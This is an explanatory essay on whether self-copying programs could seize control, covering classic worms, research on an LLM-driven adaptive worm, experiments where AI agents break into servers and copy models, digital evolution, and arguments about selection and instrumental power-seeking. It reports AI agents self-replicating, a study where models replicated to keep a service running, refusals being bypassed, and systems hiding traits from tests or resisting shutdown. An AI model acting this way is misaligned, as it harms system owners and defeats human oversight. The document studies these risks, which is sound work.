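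Welchia, a worm that appeared in August 2003, was apparently meant as a cure for Blaster, another worm that had started spreading through a flaw in Windows a week earlier. Welchia used the same flaw to enter a machine, deleted Blaster if it was there, and tried to download and install Microsoft's patch. Its author had also programmed it to remove itself in 2004. But before attacking an address, Welchia sent a short test message to check whether a machine was there, and these messages clogged networks. Many administrators found it as much trouble as Blaster, and press reports blamed it for disrupting check-in at Air Canada and much of the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network.

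As with the Morris worm, though, the makers all wrote their programs to spread. The closest case to unintended spread is the Xerox worm, which grew beyond its few machines. Code Red also got help that its author probably hadn't planned. It was designed to stop spreading at midnight on 19 July 2001, but according to Staniford and colleagues, machines with inaccurate clocks kept it alive until 1 August, when its code allowed it to spread again.

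### Why most worms lose the machines they infect

Code Red, Slammer and Witty each infected most of the machines vulnerable to them, but none of them took over the Internet. An ordinary worm has no AI model to work out new attacks, so it can use only the methods its author gave it. Code Red relied on a single flaw. Microsoft had released a patch for that flaw more than three weeks before the main outbreak, and the worm could not infect machines that had the patch.

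But owners were slow to install the patch, despite heavy news coverage. Moore and colleagues tested a random sample of the infected addresses every day and found that the share with the patch rose by only about 1.5 per cent a day in late July. After the worm returned on 1 August, that share rose from 32 to 64 per cent. By 14 August, owners had patched about 66 per cent of the tested machines in the United Kingdom but only 13 per cent in China.

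It's less clear how much the patches slowed the worm in August, though they probably don't explain the whole drop. Its growth rate fell from 1.8 to about 0.7 an hour, which Staniford and colleagues took as a sign that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable machines. But the survey found that only about a third had the patch by then, and the worm still reached about 275,000 addresses on the first day, compared with 359,000 in July. Even at 0.7 an hour, if a machine took ten hours to clean, the reproduction number would still have been 7, so patching didn't come close to stopping the worm.

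Administrators can also filter out a worm's traffic. Slammer was easy to filter because it always sent its packets to the same port, a numbered entry point that few important services used. If it had used the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port might have done more harm than the worm did. Many sites had blocked Slammer's port within an hour. By then the worm had already reached almost every machine it could, so the filters prevented few infections and mainly stopped infected machines from clogging the network.

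By then Slammer was also slowing its own spread. After about three minutes it was sending more than 55 million scans a second across the Internet, and new copies had to compete with old ones for network links. The congestion also made the worm obvious, as it had with the Morris worm. A timer that stopped the worm early would have made it harder to detect, and a program doesn't need a goal to use one. Moore and colleagues point out that if Slammer had spread for only ten minutes and then stopped, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

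Twelve hours after the Witty worm began spreading, half of the machines it had infected were inactive, and Shannon and Moore think the main reason was that the worm had crashed them. An analysis quoted in eWeek's *Fast-Moving Worm Crashes Computers* had predicted that Witty would eventually wipe itself out along with the systems it infected. The destructive payload made little difference to how far Witty spread, because the outbreak had peaked long before most of the machines crashed.

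Worms can't correct errors in their own code either. Witty's author made a mistake in how the program turned random numbers into addresses, and Kumar and colleagues calculated that the worm could never try about 10 per cent of the address space. None of its copies could detect the gap, however many there were. A human attacker who noticed the mistake could have fixed it in a few minutes.

People defending against a worm with fixed methods can change their own methods during the outbreak. They can read the worm's code, find the flaw it uses and look for a way to block it. This gives them a large advantage if they have enough time and use it. The advantage is small when the flaw remains on neglected machines for years.

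### Conficker

The Conficker worm first appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft had patched the Windows flaw that it exploited. Its creators soon released versions that also guessed weak passwords on shared folders and copied themselves to USB sticks, so the worm could reach machines that had the patch. On an infected machine, it turned off automatic updates and blocked the websites of security companies. It also closed the flaw it had come through, at least temporarily, which kept other worms out.

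Estimates of its peak size range from a few million machines to more than ten million. Such figures are often too high because home computers change addresses, so the same machine can be counted more than once. During Code Red's second outbreak, Moore and colleagues saw two million infected addresses over two weeks, but never more than about 143,000 active in the same ten minutes.

The creators of the Conficker worm built in a way to send it new instructions. Every day the worm generated a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them. Its creators could calculate the same list, register one of the names and put an update there. Security companies and researchers formed the Conficker Working Group, which worked out the names in advance and registered or blocked them first. When a later version increased the list to 50,000 names a day, the group had to get help from domain registries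 around the world.

This mostly cut the authors off from their worm. As far as anyone knows, they made little use of it, apart from installing a spam program and fake antivirus software on some machines in April 2009, and they later abandoned it. Yet about six years after the group began intercepting the worm's traffic, nearly a million machines were still infected and still trying to contact the authors. Several countries ran campaigns to help people clean their computers, but these seem to have made little difference.

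Conficker therefore came closer than the other worms to keeping hold of the computers it infected. People tried for years to get rid of it and didn't fully succeed, even though the program had no goal and its makers had abandoned it. But it never held a whole network the way the Morris worm briefly held a department at MIT. The infected machines were scattered among millions of homes and offices, and any owner who noticed the worm could remove it. It probably lasted because most owners didn't notice, since their computers worked much as before. It also didn't rule anything, since it had no instructions to carry out once its makers were gone.

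This makes it a partial counterexample at best. It shows that a program can keep many machines for years without seeking control of them, but people who did want control had designed it to survive. They made it turn off updates and block security sites, and gave it the extra ways in, and these features kept working after they lost interest.

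## What changes when the spreading program can reason?

A worm that carries an AI model can look for a way into each machine it reaches, whereas Code Red and Slammer could only repeat the methods their authors gave them. In the growth equation, this ability could raise N, the number of machines the worm can infect, and lower g, the rate at which owners clean them. But using a model also lowers s, the number of attempts each infected machine makes per second, because a model takes much longer to plan an attack than Slammer took to send a packet.

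The effect on N could be large. Suppose there are 20 well-known flaws, each on 5 per cent of a company's machines, and that having one flaw doesn't make a machine any more likely to have another. A worm that exploits a single flaw can infect 5 per cent of the machines. A worm that can exploit any of the 20 can infect 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64 per cent. If administrators fix one flaw on every machine, they may stop the first worm completely, but the second can still infect 62 per cent. Real flaws tend to cluster on neglected machines, which would lower the second worm's figures, but fixing a single flaw would still do little to stop it.

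### A worm that adapts to each machine

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (June 2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues described testing a worm of this kind on a network of 33 virtual machines. The machines imitated a company's servers, workstations and internet-connected devices, and the researchers had planted at least one known type of flaw on each. The worm relied on a large language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots. The model was open-weight, meaning its developer had published the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and anyone could run a copy. It dated from 2025 and was small enough to run on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

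The researchers ran 15 trials of seven days each and did not help the worm. On average, it correctly identified the flaw on 31.3 machines, gained administrator control of 23.1 and started a working copy of itself on 20.4. It took about five days to reach half of the network. (The paper says the worm broke into 73.8 per cent of the network, and TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt* repeats the figure. But 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure is 23.1 as a share of the 31.3 machines whose flaw the worm had identified.)

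Across all the trials, the worm made 954 attempts, and 306 of them, about one in three, produced a new copy. Only about one in 12,000 of Code Red's tries found a vulnerable machine, but the newer worm had an advantage because every machine on its test network had a flaw. The newer worm was also extremely slow. Each target took hundreds of requests to the model, and all the copies together made about 64 attempts in a week, as many as a single machine infected with Code Red made in 11 seconds.

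The equation fits this outbreak only loosely, because the number of infected machines grew roughly in a straight line at first instead of doubling repeatedly as the equation predicts. If it did apply, reaching half of 33 machines in five days would mean that an infected machine took about 35 hours to infect another, compared with 33 minutes for Code Red.

Guan and colleagues also tested the worm on three flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm could look up public write-ups of these flaws, and it gained full control of the machine in 41 of 67 attempts. Because it could work from write-ups, it didn't need its author to add each new flaw by hand, as a fixed worm does, and it could start using a flaw before most owners had installed the patch.

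The worm could also run on stolen computing power. When it infected a machine with a GPU, it could install a copy of the model there, and infected machines without a GPU sent their queries to machines that had a copy. This meant no AI company could stop the worm by closing an account. But in the main trials the model ran on a shared pool of GPUs supplied by the researchers, so the worm may have spread faster than it would have without them. The researchers tested the installation separately, and it worked in about 69 per cent of 32 attempts.

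Guan and colleagues argue that disabling any group of infected machines would not stop the worm, because the surviving copies would carry on. That holds only while at least one surviving machine can run the model. Five of the 33 machines on the test network had GPUs, so a defender who knew this could have disabled those five first.

### Can AI models copy themselves?

The researchers gave their worm ready-made tools for installing itself, because the model made too many mistakes without them. With the tools, the worm installed itself on 88 per cent of the machines it had broken into. Other tests have examined whether models can do more of the process themselves.

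In 2024, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. AI companies were already watching for this ability but have since given it less weight. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's safety policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards. The company downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the list of triggers in 2026. OpenAI moved it into a research category that no longer delays a release.

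AI models got much better at self-replication tasks between early 2023 and summer 2025. RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025, divides self-replication into getting a model's weights, getting computing power, installing the model, and keeping it running. The tasks include passing financial services' identity checks and buying time on a cloud computer. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had exceeded 60 per cent.

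AISI still thought models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. The tasks were simplified, and models did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves and staying online. RepliBench also scores the stages separately. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time, and outside a test it would have to do this without anyone noticing.

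The program would then have to stay online. Air and colleagues estimate that renting hardware for a small but capable model costs $1 to $2 an hour, or roughly $700 to $1,500 a month per copy. In the growth equation, losing a copy to an unpaid bill has the same effect as losing one because an administrator cleaned the machine. A worm on stolen hardware has no rental bill, but it has to avoid the owner's notice.

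Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested breaking in and copying as a single task. They told an AI agent to break into a particular server and install a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act as an agent. They counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
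|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

The rise from 6 to 81 per cent in nine months is striking, but it doesn't quite measure self-replication, because only the Qwen models copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead.

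In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a server in the United States, copied itself there and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same to a server in Finland, and the copy in Finland did the same to one in India. Each break-in used a different flaw. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened. That is not much slower than Code Red.

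But the agents didn't have to search for their targets. The researchers had set up each server with a single easy flaw, login details that the agent could find once it was inside, a GPU large enough for the model, and no defences. At a 33 per cent success rate, a copy would need about three such targets on average to produce one more copy. The larger Qwen model's success rate fell to 6 per cent by the third step of a similar chain, and at that rate a copy would need about 17 targets. Air and colleagues think finding enough suitable servers is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, since few machines on the public internet have the necessary GPUs.

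Uuk and colleagues are more doubtful about autonomous replication in general. In their review, they rate the evidence for it "Speculative" because the two studies they assessed point in opposite directions. In one, by Pan and colleagues, an open-weight model copied itself in 70 per cent of attempts when it already had access to the target machine. The other is RepliBench, which Uuk and colleagues count as evidence against the ability because models fell short on some stages.

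These two results are compatible, because a model can be good at copying itself onto a machine that someone has opened for it and still be bad at acquiring and keeping one. Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so their rating doesn't account for the two 2026 experiments. Those experiments weaken one of their objections, that nobody had shown the steps working together. Another objection still stands, because Uuk and colleagues define autonomous replication as creating *and maintaining* copies, and no test has yet shown a model keeping its copies running for long against people who want to remove them.

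### Would owners find it harder to remove?

Nobody tried to remove the adaptive worm either. The test network had no antivirus software, intrusion detection or active firewall, and every machine could reach every other. The claim that reasoning slows removal therefore rests on argument and has not been tested.

There is a fairly good argument that a worm that can reason would be harder to stop. After an administrator cleans a machine and patches the flaw, a surviving copy could look for another way in. Conficker needed its authors to write new versions to do this. A model that can write attacks could probably also work out how to hide, although Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their adaptive worm no help with hiding and did not tell it to try. The Witty worm could not detect the error in its own code, but according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way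 through corporate networks* (2026), the adaptive worm changed its own code, unprompted, to get past failures. Because it could do this, the researchers enforced their safety limits from outside the machines it could reach.

On the other hand, a worm that carries a language model is hard to miss in most offices. Slammer fitted into 404 bytes, while the weights of the larger Qwen model take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times as much. Copying them takes a large transfer, and running them puts a heavy load on a GPU. Air and colleagues point out that both are routine at companies that work with AI, so the worm might go unnoticed there. Defenders can also use similar models to find and fix flaws in their own systems before a worm arrives, which would bring N back down.

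How far the worm spreads depends heavily on the network, as a rough calculation shows. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If owners cleaned each machine after ten days, and the worm took 35 hours to spread from one machine to another, each infected machine would infect about seven others on average. But if only one machine in ten had a flaw the worm could use, and the worm spent 35 hours on each machine it tried, that average would fall to about 0.7 and the outbreak would die out. Owners who cleaned each machine after one day could stop the worm even on the original test network.

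Trevor Horwitz of the security company TrustNet told TechTarget that real company networks are harder to spread through than a laboratory network because they have inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools. He is probably right about the security tools. The inconsistent settings and old systems offer less protection, because they would hinder a fixed worm much more than one that can adapt to each machine. Horwitz thinks that in the near term attackers are more likely to use AI for parts of an attack than to release a worm like this.

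### Where does the goal come from?

Unlike the Morris worm, the adaptive worm chose its actions by predicting their results. It guessed what was wrong with a machine, tested the guess, and moved on to another if that one failed. When it sought administrator control of a machine, it did so to get its next copy running. Of the four levels of purpose, this is control sought as a means, and the environment being controlled is one machine at a time.

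In both experiments, people supplied the goal of spreading. Guan and colleagues built their worm to spread, and Air and colleagues put the goal into a prompt. In the second experiment, each copy passed the prompt to the next, so the goal travelled with the program much as Slammer's instructions did. Neither experiment shows a model deciding to spread for reasons of its own, so neither refutes the claim that *somebody* must intend a takeover.

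It is harder to say whether the worm intended to control the whole network, since trying to get into every machine on a network is arguably trying to take it over. But a result is intended, roughly, if the plan fails without it, and a plan to spread doesn't fail if the owners keep using their computers. Guan and colleagues note that a copy often doesn't need administrator control to replicate. They required the worm to get it mainly as proof that it could carry out an attack in several steps. A worm like this could run on every machine in a company while the staff worked as usual, so it would have spread without taking the network away from them.

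This could change once the owners started deleting copies. A program that is still trying to spread and can work out why it is failing would have a reason to interfere with the clean-up, even if its instructions never mentioned administrators. The adaptive worm had treated parts of its own code as obstacles. It is unknown whether it would treat people the same way, because no people were defending the network.

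A worm that can reason might also need much less from its author than earlier worms did. Conficker's creators had to build in every method it used to survive. Someone could give an adaptive worm a sentence or two of instructions and lose interest the next day, and the worm would keep finding new ways to carry them out. Its author would have intended it to spread, but might never have considered most of what it did afterward.

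Air and colleagues set aside the question of propensity, which is whether a model would start copying itself without such an instruction, but they cite mixed evidence on it. In a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, more than half of the models tested tried to replicate themselves when they had access to a cluster of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running. AISI, however, has reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even though the models' ability to replicate rose sharply over the same period.

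A program that can reason can also fail to spread because it refuses the task. The larger Qwen model refused in 62 per cent of its runs against the first server, often citing unauthorised access, and in 78 per cent of runs at the third step of the chain. A copy that refuses makes no further copies, so frequent refusals lower b just as a slower scanner would. Refusals are not a dependable defence, because rewording the task could get around them and anyone with an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

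## Can natural selection do the work of intent?

Suppose the copies of an AI-driven worm differed slightly in how often they refused to spread, and each passed its own tendency on. After enough rounds of copying, nearly all the surviving copies would rarely refuse, because the others would have left no descendants. The survivors might look determined to spread, as if somebody had trained them that way.

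The biologist Richard Lewontin described three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later individuals resemble the ones they came from, and some variants leave more copies than others. None of these conditions requires genes, so programs can meet them too. Most computer worms don't, because their copies are identical. The AI agents that Air and colleagues sent from server to server also copied their model exactly, so selection had no inherited differences to act on.

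### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose that a variant makes up a share x of a population, that each of its members leaves w copies per generation, and that the average for the whole population is W. In the next generation, the variant's share will be

x′ = x × w / W

This is the replicator equation for populations with separate generations. A variant's share of the population grows if it copies itself better than average and shrinks if it copies itself worse.

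For example, suppose a variant starts at 1 per cent of a population and copies 10 per cent faster per generation than the rest. Its ratio to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so it reaches half of the population after n generations, where 1.1<sup>n</sup> = 99. This gives n = ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48. The early growth is easy to miss, since the variant has only about 2.5 per cent of the population after ten generations and 9 per cent after 24. It takes about another 48 generations to go from half of the population to 99 per cent.

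When generations overlap, the equation becomes dx/dt = x(f − F), where f is the variant's growth rate and F is the population's average. With two variants whose growth rates differ by s, this simplifies to dx/dt = sx(1 − x), which gives the same S-shaped curve as the equation for the spread of a worm. If a generation took 35 hours, roughly the time the adaptive worm needed to get from one machine to the next, 48 generations would take 70 days. At Code Red's 33 minutes per generation, the same 48 would take a little over a day.

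The equation doesn't include the reason for the advantage. Conficker's programmers made the worm turn off automatic updates because they knew that updates would remove it. Suppose instead that a worm made errors when it copied itself, and one of these errors caused a copy to turn off updates. That copy would stay on its machines for longer and leave more copies, and eventually most of the worms would turn off updates. An administrator couldn't tell from the worm's behaviour whether a programmer had chosen it or it had spread after a copying error.

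Such an error would probably take a very long time to occur in the imaginary worm, because a random change to an ordinary program nearly always breaks it. To watch programs evolve, researchers have had to build environments where random changes are less likely to break a program.

### Programs that evolved

The biologist Thomas Ray built a virtual computer called Tierra. Ray (1991) started with a single hand-written program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. Messenger's *Digital Darwinism* (1992) gives the size of Tierra's memory as 60,000 instructions, enough for 750 such programs. The programs competed for this space and for processor time. The system occasionally changed their instructions at random, and when the memory filled up, it deleted some of the programs, mostly the oldest.

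Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost their copying code and used a neighbour's instead. These parasites took less time to copy because they were shorter, so they did well as long as there were enough complete programs to exploit. Later, some programs became immune to the parasites, and others diverted the parasites' processor time into copying themselves. Ray also found programs that could reproduce only in groups, and cheats that invaded the groups. He had written none of these, and no program contained any representation of a host or a victim.

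Ray supplied the first self-copying program, but Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started without one in *Computational Life*. They filled a virtual "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. Only 10 of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, so most of each program was meaningless. In every round, or epoch, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as one program, and split it in two. A program could overwrite itself or its partner while it ran. Nothing in the system scored the programs or rewarded copying.

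Self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs. Few of these programs can have been present at the start, because a takeover happened in only 3 of 1,000 runs that lasted 128 epochs. When the researchers planted a working self-copier in a random soup, it took over within 128 epochs only 22 per cent of the time, because other programs could overwrite it while it was still rare. The replicator equation leaves out such chance losses, which matter most when a variant has only a few copies.

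Agüera y Arcas and colleagues thought the copiers arose mainly because the programs kept modifying one another. A later paper by some of the same researchers casts doubt on this. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested each program directly for the ability to copy itself. The interacting soup went through about 5 million programs on average before the first copier appeared, compared with 29 million for purely random strings and only 450,000 for random strings in which about half the bytes were instructions. Interaction was therefore not especially good at producing a first copier, though a copier couldn't spread without it. When the researchers blocked the more complex kinds of copying, copiers still appeared but no longer took over.

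Self-copying programs don't arise by chance in every programming language. In one called SUBLEQ, the shortest copier that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose in billions of executions. A second version allowed a 25-byte copier, but none arose there either. In both versions, a copier that the researchers planted often took over.

Unlike the worms, the self-copying programs that filled this soup had no author. But the researchers were hoping such programs would appear, and they built a world in which any program could overwrite any other. Nobody tried to stop the programs from spreading or to remove them afterward.

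### Oxygen and antibiotics

Biology has examples on a much larger scale. About 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to build up in an atmosphere that had contained almost none. It came from cyanobacteria, microbes that use sunlight to split water and give off oxygen as waste. They did well because water and sunlight are available almost everywhere, and they would have done so even if the oxygen had harmed none of their rivals. But oxygen is poisonous to many microbes that evolved without it, and their descendants now live mostly in places such as deep mud and animal guts.

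Few changes to an environment have been bigger than the one cyanobacteria made to the atmosphere, and no organism intended it. But nobody was running the atmosphere beforehand or trying to restore it afterwards. The case shows that something without a purpose can spread and cause disruption worldwide, but it is little evidence of whether such a thing could keep control of an environment that people were trying to take back.

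Antibiotic resistance is a better test of holding, because doctors are trying to get rid of the bacteria and can plan ahead. Suppose one bacterium in a million is resistant to a drug, and each course of treatment kills 99 per cent of the ordinary bacteria and none of the resistant ones. The ratio of resistant to ordinary bacteria then grows a hundredfold with each course. If the population recovers between courses, about one bacterium in 10,000 is resistant after the first, one in 100 after the second, and half after the third. Real numbers vary widely, and resistant bacteria often grow more slowly when the drug is absent. But hospitals were finding penicillin-resistant infections in the 1940s, within a few years of the drug's introduction.

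Bacteria can become resistant to a drug without understanding it. When doctors use the drug, they kill the susceptible bacteria and leave the survivors with less competition. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that bacteria can also copy resistance genes from quite different lineages, so each species doesn't have to wait for its own mutation.

Natural selection can replace one part of intent, which is finding another way when the first is blocked. A burglar who finds the front door locked tries the window. A population of bacteria does something similar when a drug kills all but the few that already happened to resist it. This requires a large population and many deaths, and it can't prepare bacteria for a drug that none of them has met. Selection can also fail, as it did when vaccination wiped out smallpox. And although resistant bacteria may persist in a patient or a ward for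 a long time, they never take over the hospital, because the staff still decide whom to admit and what to do next.

### Did AI skip evolution?

The disagreement about AI starts with whether natural selection applies to it at all. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that it hasn't applied so far. In their view, intelligence helps a system reach goals but doesn't supply them. Animals have a survival instinct because their ancestors needed one to leave descendants. AI systems had no such ancestors, so they have no instinct to survive or urge to dominate. They add that intelligence and dominance don't always go together even in animals, since female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy.

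This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a clever enough machine will automatically want to be in charge. But a system that hadn't evolved could still seek control because control helps with some other goal. The argument also covers only drives, and resistant bacteria spread without having any. It would stop applying if AI systems began to evolve.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will meet all of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, because they vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and some get copied far more than others. Hendrycks asks readers to imagine two systems, one easy to switch off and the other so involved in a company's daily work that switching it off would be inconvenient. The company is more likely to keep the second. If this happens often enough, systems that are hard to switch off will become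 common, even if no system resists being switched off and no developer wanted that result. Hendrycks expects competition between firms to add to this effect.

Hendrycks calls such systems "selfish", meaning that their behaviour helps them propagate at others' expense, whether or not they intend it. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, bears no malice when it makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat the ant. The definition is broad enough to cover an AI system that takes over somebody's job without even knowing what a human is. In an appendix, he also grants that selfishness in this sense doesn't have to involve seeking power or preserving oneself. So even if selfish systems spread, showing that they would take control and keep it requires a further argument.

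In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, inherit their traits and leave different numbers of puppies, and many breeds have become gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or didn't let them breed. Boudry and Friederich argue that it matters who controls reproduction. Breeders control the reproduction of a domesticated population, and a population that regains that control has "gone feral". By this standard, today's AI systems are domesticated, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

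Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that domesticated doesn't mean safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill, but in both cases the danger comes from what the breeders want. Like Hendrycks, they expect that if AI systems did compete for survival over many generations without human supervision, those systems would strive for dominance and resist being switched off.

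### Who decides what to copy?

Hendrycks had already argued that breeders have less choice than it seems. A company that picks the most competitive system is mostly doing what the market forces it to do, and once people depend on a system, it may be too late to breed a better one. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators rejected unsafe designs. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and even its developers don't fully understand how it works.

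The replicator equation helps show what each side would need to establish. Suppose that being hard to switch off makes a system spread 10 per cent faster per generation, and that people notice and withdraw a share r of the systems with this trait before they are copied. The ratio of these systems to the rest then changes by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − r) each generation. If people withdraw 5 per cent, the factor is 1.045, and the trait grows from 1 per cent of systems to half of them in about 104 generations, compared with 48 if people withdraw none. To make the trait decline, people have to withdraw more than one in 11 of the systems that have it.

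Hendrycks would therefore have to show that the people who choose what to copy will miss or tolerate such traits often enough for the traits to spread, and that this will continue for many generations. Boudry and Friederich would have to show that those people can recognise the traits and will keep rejecting them even when they are profitable. Nobody seems to have measured either the traits' advantage or their rate of rejection in real AI systems. The same equation covers natural and artificial selection, so calling the process one or the other doesn't settle the disagreement.

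Breeders can only reject what they can see, so a system that hid its selfish traits might pass their tests. Boudry and Friederich think this argument is close to circular, because a system that deceives its breeders in order to survive must already be selfish. They are right about deliberate deception, but selection can also produce concealment that nobody planned, much as moths can come to match the bark they rest on. If a test removes every system it catches behaving badly, the systems that remain will include any whose bad behaviour it happens to miss. Boudry and Friederich point out that such concealment could build up gradually only if many generations passed without the developers noticing and changing the test.

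The number of people choosing also matters. The Living Library's *Evolvable AI* summarises work by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without them. They argue that open-weight models are already closer to an ecosystem, because they are easy to copy and modify and many different people choose which versions to keep. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that thousands of breeders with different tastes are still breeders, and that medieval farmers produced their crops this way. That seems right as long as a person makes each choice. But human choice offers less protection against a trait that many of those people want for their own reasons, such as an ability to get past security systems.

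Boudry nevertheless thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any attempt to remove them that isn't completely effective would work like an antibiotic, leaving behind the variants that are hardest to remove. Boudry accepts this but expects a long arms race, and points to decades of computer viruses that never led to catastrophe. Most of those viruses did not evolve, which weakens the comparison. Boudry and Friederich themselves list them as programs that reproduce without any source of variation. Defenders mostly faced people who had to write each new version.

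A feral population might take control with or without intent. If Boudry and Friederich are right about where selection leads, its members would eventually want control for its own sake, even though nobody had given them that goal. But the population might also take control without its members ever developing such a desire, much as resistant bacteria have survived medical treatment for some 80 years without wanting anything.

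## When would a system with some other goal seek control?

Control might help a system with whatever goal it already has, so it doesn't need an evolved drive to seek control. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues for this reason that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. Omohundro expected sufficiently advanced systems of any design to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless designers take care to prevent it. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) rejects the argument and quotes Omohundro's prediction that such a system will "try to break into other machines and make copies of itself", even if nobody programmed it to. Omohundro's system would do this because it helped with some other goal, whereas the 1988 worm did both because Morris wrote the code for it.

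### From useful to pursued

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is something an agent seeks because it helps to achieve something else. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system has a goal that extends into the future, and it chooses actions by predicting their results.
2. Some things would raise its chance of success whatever the goal, or nearly so. Examples are continuing to exist, keeping the same goal and having more resources.
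3. The system is intelligent enough to recognise this.
4. Therefore it will probably pursue those things.

Bostrom also argues that intelligence and goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent system might have the sole goal of counting the grains of sand on a beach. If he is right, making a system more intelligent makes the third premise more likely to hold without making the system's goal more benign.

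The argument doesn't require the system to enjoy power or fear death. Bostrom dislikes Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file their tax returns to avoid trouble, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The system also doesn't have to protect any particular machine. A program might have no reason to resist deletion if a copy elsewhere would keep pursuing the same goal.

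The weakest point is the move from the second premise to the conclusion, which Bostrom makes within a single sentence with the word "implying". Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with most of their goals, yet few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a system whose only goal is to bring somebody milk from the shop as soon as possible should not stop to gather resources, since that would delay the milk.

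One reply is that acquiring resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent system. Gallow objects that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the system's desires. The objection seems hasty, because the chance of failure depends on ability as well as desire. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, observes that most people wouldn't devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The thesis is therefore most convincing for a capable system with a long task and few obstacles, and least convincing for a short task on a well-secured machine.

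Gallow also tested the thesis formally, by imagining a perfectly rational system with randomly chosen desires and asking which choices it would favour. He found that the system would tend to prefer leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires and having more choices later. He found no general tendency to seek survival or resources, although either might come with having more choices. He concluded that the results give at most weak support to the idea that superintelligence would be catastrophic by default.

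### Control as a means, harm as a side effect

A system with a badly chosen goal can do serious harm without seeking control. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a fault in its goals, sends electricity only to town A during certain storms. Town B loses electricity, but the system does not try to gain or keep power. If it broke into other computers to calculate better routes to town A, or blocked engineers from taking it off the grid, it would be seeking control as a means to its goal.

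A system can also intend to take control without intending the harm that results. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a system that turns the planet into computers to prove a mathematical conjecture. The system intends to control the planet's matter because its plan requires that. The plan doesn't require anyone to die, and the proof would go just as well if everyone moved to Mars first, so the deaths are a side effect even if the system predicts every one of them.

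Bengio's *How Rogue AIs may Arise* describes a scenario in which someone asks an AI system to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity because people are the main obstacle. The system kills people as a means to its goal, but its plan might not involve taking control at all. So when someone says that an AI system "didn't mean to" harm people, we learn very little about whether it meant to take control.

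### A theorem about being switched off

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the convergence claim for idealised agents. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A policy is a rule for what to do in every state, and an optimal policy gets the agent as much reward as possible. The theorem concerns which actions are optimal for most of the rewards an agent might have.

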